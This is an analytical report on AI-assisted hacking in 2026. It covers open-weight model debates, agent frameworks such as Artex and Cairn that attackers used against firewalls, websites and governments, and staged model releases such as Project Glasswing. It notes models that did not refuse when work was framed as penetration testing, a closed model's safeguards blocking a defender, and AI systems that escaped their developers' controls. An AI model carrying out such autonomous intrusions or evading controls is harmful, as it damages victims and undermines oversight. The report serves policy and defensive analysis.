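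In a 27 July statement of Anthropic's position on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main concern was authoritarian governments with powerful AI, whether or not they published the weights. His secondary concern was misuse, including cyberattacks, and he thought open models potentially riskier because nobody can easily monitor or withdraw them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Forlini summarises the statement as a warning of widespread and potentially devastating cyberattacks, which is less cautious than the statement itself.

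Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had been sceptical of such warnings since April. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that open models kept up with closed ones on important tests but not in working reliably as agents, though he conceded that a Mythos-level open model was a more nuanced case than earlier scares. In the autumn, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but thought risk would accelerate rather than change suddenly. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been available for over a month with little visible effect.

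A series of serious flaws followed, including PHP2Shell. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He also pointed out that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, since the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious web page.

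Seeing few attacks in September is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been released in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws with it. The defenders had not necessarily fixed them all, but with an open-weight Mythos in April, attackers would have started at the same time as they did.

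A month is also too short to judge. Reported intrusions through the phf flaw did not rise sharply until six months after its disclosure, and Allodi and colleagues estimated that mass attackers wait at least 100 to 400 days before adopting a new exploit. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, similarly attributed the lack of any increase in zero-day attacks by mid-September to opportunistic attackers still getting all the access they needed through flaws that were years old. Sanabria nevertheless expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could carry out a whole attack.

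October's events do not settle the argument in Anthropic's favour either. Defenders also find more flaws with AI, so their work may partly explain a surge in disclosures. Actual attacks are better evidence, but attackers do not always depend on open models. Forlini describes a hacker whose AI agents broke into about 100 companies from late September onwards, at a cost of about $5,000. The hacker used both DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's closed Claude Code, so it is hard to say how much would have changed if only closed models had been available.

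Critics have also questioned Anthropic's motives. Some, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that stricter scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei denied that this was the aim. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence. AISI and Epoch AI have supplied such evidence that open models can now do advanced hacking and that nobody can recall them. How much harm will follow is much less certain.

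*Open Questions On Open Weights* gives another argument for waiting. Criminals who hack with open models would cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and society could respond as it happened. Society would not have that chance with an AI system that hid its intentions until it could take control. The argument is reasonable if the damage builds up gradually. But seeing the damage would help only with decisions about later models, because governments and developers could not take back the one that caused it.

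### Do open models help defenders more?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, discovered that an AI agent was attacking its systems. It first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help fend off the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

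The case shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, when there may be no time to ask for an exception. It is much weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and it had the staff and equipment to use a very large one at short notice, which most organisations under attack lack. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A closed-model company could also have met Hugging Face's need by approving it in advance to use a less restricted model. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

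Registration works less well for people whom these companies don't know or don't approve. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai defended the release of GLM-5.3 by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Many technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, signed a letter in July urging the US government not to restrict open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and wanted tests before release to settle the question for each field.

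Such tests can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly people will install the fixes it helps produce. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program can use GLM-5.3 to find and repair a flaw without asking anyone's permission. An attacker can then use the same model and the repair to write an exploit that will work on every copy of the program that hasn't been updated.

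## Which attackers have gained from AI tools so far?

AI tools have helped people with little hacking skill break into poorly protected systems and helped state-linked groups attack many more targets at once. Cases are most informative when investigators could read the attacker's instructions to the AI or knew what the same group had done before. A large number of victims doesn't by itself show whether the attacker needed AI.

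### Attackers who depended on AI

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes the seller could not have built or repaired its main parts, including the encryption, without Claude. Anthropic had the seller's conversations with Claude, so it had unusually good evidence that the seller depended on it. But selling ransomware takes less skill than using it, because the buyer still has to break into a network and get a victim to pay.

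Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker had used AI to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical ability and relied on several commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and produce commands. It did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software. The owners had left the log-in pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker mostly failed at anything more complicated, and moved on from well-protected targets to easier ones.

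Because of weak passwords, this attacker didn't need to find a flaw, build an exploit or use a published one. AI did much of the labour and programming for the remaining steps.

### Artex and Cairn

By the summer of 2026, free software could run most of such an attack by itself. Artex and Cairn are agent frameworks, programs that divide a job among several AI agents, give them tools and pass each agent's findings to the others. People use both for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. According to *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study for the security company NorForge, a Cairn user sets a starting point and a goal. The agents then post each fact they discover on a shared board and decide what to try next, and the user can add hints.

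Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models, which showed no sign of refusing when the user described the work as penetration testing. These attackers therefore did not need a jailbreak.

A developer known as Autumn-27 published Artex on GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, and the developer removed it on 8 October. The developer said in a statement that the attacks were contrary to the tool's purpose and that Artex would become closed-source, but several people were still offering copies (Cox, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, 2026). The Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the free version of a similar tool after attackers abused it, but independent versions remain available (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook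 Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026).

Many unrelated people took up Artex, as happened with the Mirai source code. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, a report for the security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) count hundreds of modified versions and warn against treating all Artex attacks as one campaign. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identifies 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, 1,608 of which anyone on the internet could reach at the time.

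Those figures are not a count of criminals. Snorre found legitimate testers among the owners of open Cairn control panels, and some Artex users are probably legitimate too. An open panel is also weak evidence that its owner is a novice, because Artex exposed its control panel to the internet by default.

### Break-ins for $50 each

Cairn is the clearest example of what less skilled attackers can do with a framework. The $5,000 campaign that Forlini described began on 25 September 2026 and targeted more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into about 100 of them, or roughly 8%, including those of the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The campaign cost roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per break-in.

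Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, judged that Cairn's criminal users had almost no technical skill. Some typed requests as brief as "fetch credit cards", and the agents found them. Most of the flaws were basic, such as accounts with too many permissions or websites that accepted malicious files. The users had also left their own control panels open, so other criminals could have taken what they stole.

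The busiest of these attackers probably had some skill of their own. Snorre linked 14 open panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking operation. Its tasks listed shopping sites in four countries, chosen by visitor numbers, and software had already checked that each site could take an order. The operation also seems to have fed these tasks to Cairn automatically. An AI model may have written the software for this, but somebody had decided which sites were worth attacking and how to make money from them, which is more than a script kiddie usually does.

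The evidence also comes only from people who left their panels open. Snorre saw no obvious state activity on more than 20 malicious panels, but assumed that state groups would know how to lock theirs. The sample therefore makes Cairn's users as a whole look less skilled than they are. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups had used Cairn for theft and for lasting access to networks.

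Sanabria uses the 2016 theft of data from the taxi company Uber to explain why an attacker would accept a failure rate of more than 90%. The two thieves had paid a programmer for a script that tested leaked passwords, and it gave them more than 100,000 working log-ins. They had used hardly any of these by the time they were arrested. There were far more easy targets than criminals with time to attack them. An agent framework does the time-consuming work, and at $4 an attempt its user can afford to fail often.

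Some attackers also steal access to AI services, which they can use without finding a buyer. In October 2026, an attacker's AI agent spent two days trying to break into OpenCode, a platform for programming with AI. It got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases, according to Forlini. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Amazon found Artex users stealing log-ins for AI models and then using those models to run further attacks. A thief can use these log-ins without criminal-market contacts or a ransom negotiation, which makes the last step of an attack much easier for a beginner.

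### Groups that were already skilled

State-linked hackers had agents before the free frameworks appeared. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had got into a few. Anthropic later gave the campaign the highest possible risk score, 100, although the group had used about as many techniques as attackers the company considers medium-risk. The group differed from those attackers in the software it had built around the model, which let an agent carry out one stage of an attack after another. Anthropic expects such software to become a better sign of a dangerous attacker than the questions someone asks a model. But eight months after the November report, Artex offered software of this kind free to anyone.

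The best-documented skilled user of Artex is Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-backed espionage group active since 2021. Its campaign began on 17 October 2026, nine days after Autumn-27 withdrew Artex. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, intelligence agencies, and defence and semiconductor companies.

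According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, quoted in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), a human intruder typically entered up to 40 commands an hour over the previous 15 years, but with Artex the rate could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have been failed guesses that an expert would not have tried, so the nearly fortyfold increase in commands doesn't imply an equal increase in progress.

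The number of victims is also less certain than the headlines suggest. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had either confirmed a break-in or had "moderate confidence" of one at about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers after a break-in at only nine organisations. For at least 12 others, KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) mentions only password guessing and searches for log-in details. The campaign was still running when CrowdStrike published, so the number of confirmed victims may have grown since.

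According to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), a human operator still ran the campaign, directing a hierarchy of agents that changed course when blocked and avoided computers with strong security software. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for planning alone. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, more than a quarter of the budget for the entire 1,200-site campaign. Money therefore still matters, though these sums are small for a state. The group probably adopted Artex to gain more access in less time, not because it had a new mission, according to KIberblick.

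Another Chinese state-linked group, Storm-0940, used Artex against a supplier. Microsoft blamed the group for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service many smaller companies depend on. The FBI's November notice first said that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), posted six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins, and this is the safer claim.

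Other users are harder to rank. Palo Alto Networks traced 25 operations with Cairn in August and September to Chinese-speaking hackers, though language alone doesn't show that a government was involved. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the hackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. Their success rate of about half, compared with 8% in the 1,200-site campaign, may reflect better attackers, easier targets or more effort on each target. Sabin also cites Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) as reporting that Cairn was used in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector.

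Skilled attackers can choose, for each target, which parts of an attack to automate and which to do themselves. In a campaign described in Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, software surveyed the targets and a person then exploited them by hand, stealing data and leaving themselves a way to regain access. Novices lack the skill to take over by hand, so they are limited to what AI agents can do.

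### What the national figures can show

Several organisations reported a sharp rise in attacks in the autumn of 2026. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That daily rate was at least seven times the rate in the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. The PHP2Shell flaw cannot explain the rise, because the first known attempts to use it came on 17 October. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches, but the total doesn't show how many. One break-in at a supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

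The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did connect the increase with AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) covers the agency's 24 November statement, which reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Cheap models and resold access would suit attackers with little money, but other attackers use cheap models as well, including Vapor Panda, which used DeepSeek.

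The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes largely automated campaigns against government and other critical sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Investigators can recognise such attacks by their speed, by how quickly agents alter failed requests and by how soon they use newly found passwords. The warning is good evidence that automated attacks are widespread, but it includes no count of them and no ranking of the attackers.

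Security companies have published counts of their own:

- CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a day of the month left, Kapko reported.
- McCarthy and Ramati counted 20 newly disclosed incidents in about three weeks to 23 November. Requests for help from Wiz's emergency team had tripled.
- Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists only seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, and these include AI systems that escaped their developers' controls.

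These counts depend on what investigators can recognise. AI agents are easy to recognise at present because they often put words such as "pentest" in the names of the accounts and files they create. Part of the rise may reflect investigators learning in October what to look for, and an attacker who removes the labels may not appear in the counts. A fast attack on many victims doesn't prove that the attacker used AI. Sabin reports that in November an unknown group infected about 178 major websites through a shared service in less than a day, apparently without AI.

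None of the counts separates new attackers from existing ones who have become busier. To do that, investigators would need to know how many of the groups they saw in October had been active a year earlier, and how many targets each had attacked then. The FBI's November notice states that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, which is a judgement about what the tool makes possible. The notice singles out two campaigns. A state-linked group carried out the attack through ConnectWise. The other campaign was a theft for profit from South Korean financial institutions, which exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

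### What happens when novices get help in a trial?

Controlled trials avoid this problem because researchers choose the participants. In Aguirre and colleagues' hacking trial, almost nobody finished the harder chains of tasks, even with a chatbot's help, but an AI agent later solved all of them by itself.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on another trial, which tested whether AI models could help people with hands-on work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

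| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four or five people in each group completed the series, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference, in growing cells, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The AI group also probably got further through tasks they did not finish. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic benefit from the models of mid-2025, but a modest benefit remains possible. It cannot show what effect the much stronger models of late 2026 would have.

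A beginner can learn from a written procedure that a sample must stay sterile, but steady hands and the experience to notice that something looks wrong usually come from practice, often beside someone who already has those skills. Participants in the hacking trial had a similar difficulty when they had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. The agent removed that difficulty by doing the work for them, which is possible because every action in a simulated attack is a command to a computer, whereas in an ordinary laboratory a person still has to handle the samples.

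Some hacking skills remain hard to pass on even so. The recent cases suggest which ones:

- **Staying unnoticed.** Artex produces a great deal of suspicious traffic. The FBI lists several attempts to reach the computers that control a company's network, all of which security software blocked.
- **Protecting one's own operation.** Many users left their control panels, and sometimes their victims' secrets, open to strangers.
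- **Judging what access is worth.** An agent that finds card numbers has done what its user asked, but someone still has to turn a less obvious discovery, such as a supplier's log-in, into money or intelligence.

An attacker's clumsiness helps defenders less than it used to. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that autonomous attacks may be easier to detect, but that thieves may only need to take something valuable before defenders stop them. Some Artex users went from choosing a target to high-level access in under three hours, so a company whose security staff respond the next morning gains little from an attack being easy to detect.

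### A narrower gap or a higher level for everyone?

The gap between two attackers narrows if the weaker one improves by a larger factor than the stronger. The general level rises if both improve. Both can happen at once, and the effect can differ between easy and difficult targets. The following monthly break-in figures are invented.

| | Without agents | With agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
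| Novice, poorly protected targets | 1 | 80 | 80-fold |
| Expert team, poorly protected targets | 20 | 400 | 20-fold |
| Novice, well-protected targets | 0 | 0 | None |
| Expert team, well-protected targets | 1 | 5 | Fivefold |

On poorly protected targets, the expert team went from 20 times as many break-ins as the novice to five times as many, but the absolute gap grew from 19 break-ins a month to 320. On well-protected targets, only the experts have gained.

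The real cases fit this pattern fairly well. People who could not have written their own tools got into hundreds of firewalls and websites, nearly always because the owners had made basic mistakes, and the FortiGate attacker gave up where protection was better. Vapor Panda could already break into governments, and agents let it target 200 organisations in 11 days. AI tools have thus made less skilled attackers more capable and let skilled attackers reach more targets, but the gains for less skilled attackers depend on a supply of easy targets.

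In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Meyers went further, saying that would-be hackers used to lack the skill, but "now you only need the intent to be successful." This is nearly true for an attacker who doesn't care which of 1,200 shopping sites they break into, but much less true for one who wants a particular company, which may be among the 92% where the agents fail. Townsend (2026) uses a better word, "reach", in the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, because reach concerns how many targets an attacker can try, not how difficult a target they can break into.

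The comparison over time is the weakest part of this evidence, because nobody has measured the same novices and expert groups before and after they adopted agents, against equally difficult targets. Experts are also better at hiding, so their gains may be larger than those publicly reported.

Less skilled attackers can harm well-protected organisations without breaking into them, by taking up the time of the specialists who investigate break-ins. In the invented example, if 100 novices were active for every expert team, novices would account for about 95% of the break-ins at poorly protected targets once everyone had agents. Their victims call the same specialists that a ministry needs when a state group gets into its network. Hultquist told Sabin that by mid-November, firms that investigate break-ins were at capacity worldwide and some were turning cases away.

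## Does releasing a capable model in stages give defenders useful time?

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and to everyone else later. The argument for this is that defenders could prepare for a wave of attacks if they had the new tools before attackers did. It assumes that the capability will eventually reach everyone, because other developers will match it and somebody will publish the weights. The first developer can't prevent that, but it can let the makers of important software use the model first to find and fix flaws in it. When attackers get a similar model, fewer of the flaws it finds will remain unfixed. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time".

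OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had built and published their own copy of the full-size model. The delay gave researchers time to study GPT-2, but they could not use it to fix a weakness that spam depends on. Staged release is more useful when the threat is attacks on software flaws, because defenders can use the time to remove the flaws.

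### Current forms of staged release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws that CAISI also used, Mythos Preview could run arbitrary code inside Chrome's JavaScript engine in 21 cases. No other model using the same agent software could do this for any of the flaws.

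Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic, could use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that it did not name. It promised participants up to $100 million of free use of the model and set aside $4 million for groups that secure open-source software. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

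Since June, Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public gets a version with safeguards, and vetted organisations can get a less restricted version of the same model. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the Mythos version of the November pair, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI also reserves its most capable hacking models for registered organisations. This kind of vetting has no end date, so it limits who gets the full ability without setting a time for wider release.

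On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after safety tests and after selected security partners had used the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. Z.ai also offered to check open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that, according to Z.ai, the company's models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

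Z.ai planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users even after the release, but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the published model.

### What Project Glasswing changed

AI tools were improving for everyone in 2026, so counting flaws before and after April would not isolate Glasswing's effect. Mosk therefore compared the change in disclosed flaws at 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with the change at 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms could not join Glasswing because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. The comparison removes any growth common to both groups, and the remaining difference is an estimate of the effect of access, provided that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

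Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 a month for a firm that used to disclose 29. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous number. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the memory errors that AI finds most easily. Disclosures began to rise in March, when partners were already using the model. Mosk repeated the comparison with an imaginary launch a year earlier and found no effect.

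The number of flaws credited to the average firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32. This is the most direct evidence that Mythos Preview was responsible, but it accounts for only about a third of the overall increase. Reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, roughly tripled. Most of these additional reports came from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024, some of whom may have been using public AI models.

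The main comparison may also include the effect of other US models, because the Chinese firms couldn't use those either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Glasswing began. Mosk addresses this with a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China, including security companies, chipmakers and banks. These firms were not in Glasswing at the launch but were not barred from using public US models.

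Compared with these firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%. This comparison stops in May 2026 because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. In the main comparison, the increase was about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, so the two comparisons agree fairly well for the period they share. The larger increase in the main comparison came later, when only Chinese firms remained as a reliable comparison, so it is less certain how much of it was due to Mythos Preview.

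Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one with no such background, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Few researchers stopped altogether. Firms without the model may therefore have gained experienced researchers who no longer wanted to compete with it. But even a researcher who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

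### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, and the share of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when they were disclosed, fell by about 70%. Relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, the zero-day share fell by about 60%, and the share exploited within three months fell by about two-thirds.

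These figures do not show that Glasswing prevented attacks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Thirteen firms disclosing 29 flaws each make a total of 377 a month, and 6.5 is about 1.7% of that. If disclosures double and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves even though no attack has been prevented. The share of zero-days falls for the same reason. Firms often learn of a zero-day because someone is attacking with it, whereas attackers usually weren't using the flaws that firms find by searching their own code.

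Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". It rests on very few attacks, and the main three-month comparison includes only eight exploited flaws at the Chinese firms. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light later, at a median of 175 days after disclosure, while the median for Glasswing firms is the day of disclosure. The data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws at Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

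Still, attacks did not double when disclosures did. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws did keep pace with disclosures, rising by about two-thirds relative to the non-Chinese firms. Attackers therefore had more free code but apparently did not use more of it within three months. This fits Allodi and colleagues' finding that mass attackers are slow to replace an exploit that still works.

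The study ends too early to test the main argument for a head start, that it prevents attacks once attackers have a comparable model. Its three-month results cover flaws disclosed by June, and GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. Attackers had also largely prepared the zero-days they used that summer before Glasswing began, so if the programme reduced the supply of zero-days, the effect should appear later.

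The most important limit is that Mosk could see when a software maker released a fix, but not when anyone installed it.

### How much of the danger can a head start remove?

A head start protects a system only if defenders find the flaw, the maker fixes it and the system's owner installs the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find 60% of the flaws during the head start, makers fix 80% of those, and owners install 70% of the fixes. Then only about 34% of the exposure (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7) is gone by the time everyone gets the model, even though each step went fairly well.

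A longer window can improve all three factors, but the gain in installation is the most predictable. A model can search a program in hours or days, and running it again may turn up little that is new. Users keep installing fixes for months, even if the model finds nothing more. If they patch 90% of systems in six months, as in the earlier calculation, they will have patched 70% after about 96 days and 86% after another 60.

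| Change to the example | Found | Fixed | Installed | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| 60 more days for installation | 60% | 80% | 86% | 41% |
| A better search in the same time | 75% | 80% | 70% | 42% |
| Makers fix everything that defenders find | 60% | 100% | 70% | 42% |

Two extra months therefore help about as much as a considerably better search. A two-week delay like Z.ai's helps far less. Even if makers released all their fixes on the first day of the delay, users would install only about 16% of them before it ended, removing less than 8% of the exposure.

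The calculation may understate the benefit in one respect, because it assumes attackers are equally likely to find any flaw. Attackers with a similar model will probably find many of the same flaws defenders did. If defenders had already found 90% of the flaws that attackers would later look for, the head start would remove about 50% of the exposure.

How quickly makers can fix flaws is uncertain. Mosk found no sign that Glasswing firms became slower after the launch. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But these fixes were already slow before the launch. A typical one took about 109 days, and the firms fixed only 28% of the flaws within 90 days. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their own users, were much faster, with a median of one day after disclosure both before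 and after the launch.

The study may also miss a large backlog of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk's main estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, 10,000 disclosures would take about 21 months. This is a rough guide, since some findings may be duplicates and others concern software from outside these firms. But if it is approximately right, software makers could not have fixed all these flaws before attackers got a comparable model.

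### How long did the head start last?

| Event in 2026 | Days after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Launch partners already using the model, March | Several weeks before |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 released to the public with safeguards, 23 April | 16 |
| Access extended to about 150 more organisations, 2 June | 56 |
| GLM-5.3 announced, 14 August | 129 |
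| GLM-5.3 weights published, late August | About 143 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro weights published, 4 November | 211 |

The launch partners had nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, plus the weeks before the announcement. The organisations that joined in June had less than three months. At the installation rate used above, a fix published on 7 April would have been about 83% installed by the time the weights came out, but one published on 1 August only about 29%.

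Whether the window closed in late August depends on how closely GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that comparable models "have now arrived", but *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the match as near rather than exact. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's tests, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's. These results are not quite comparable, since the older GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in Z.ai's tests and 21.4% in CAISI's. CAISI might have given GLM-5.3 about 50%, so it was probably a little weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

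The head start that a staged release gives defenders can end sooner for one skill than for another. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 80 days after Mythos 5, which was released in June, and GLM-5.3 had already caught up at finding flaws. According to Baptista and Chen, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Mythos 5 was still well ahead at building exploits, with 78.0% on ExploitBench.

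Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, gives a later end date for the window. The window for Mythos Preview's abilities thus lasted between 143 and 211 days from the announcement, depending on how close a match one requires. It was clearly still open in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3, then a leading open model, it failed to gain full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, gained full control in an average of 20.

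The window was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in the next six to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out just over three months after the prediction, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's came out less than six months after it. A software maker that had scheduled its fixes around the prediction would have finished too late.

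### Defenders without access

Project Glasswing began with some of the world's richest software companies, all based in the United States. Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, although a private company imposed the exclusion. If developers keep giving their best models first to selected firms in selected countries, a country's security will depend partly on whether its companies are chosen.

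Excluding some countries also leaves people elsewhere exposed. Many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products in Mosk's data are in routers and cameras from companies such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Botnets take over these devices in large numbers, and the Mirai attacks showed that criminals can use such devices against targets anywhere. So when a Chinese router maker cannot use an American model, American websites may suffer too.

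The exclusion does have a security rationale, however, because Chinese law requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. If a Chinese firm used Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own products, the state would learn of them before most users had a fix. A developer could instead search foreign products itself and report the flaws to their makers, but Chinese makers would still have to report them to the ministry.

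Excluded companies can also turn to domestic models. Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese security company 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system could match Mythos at finding flaws. Wagner described Z.ai's offer to open-source projects as a kind of "Project Glasswing" with Chinese characteristics. Such programmes may reduce the excluded companies' disadvantage, but they also mean more developers are building models with strong hacking skills.

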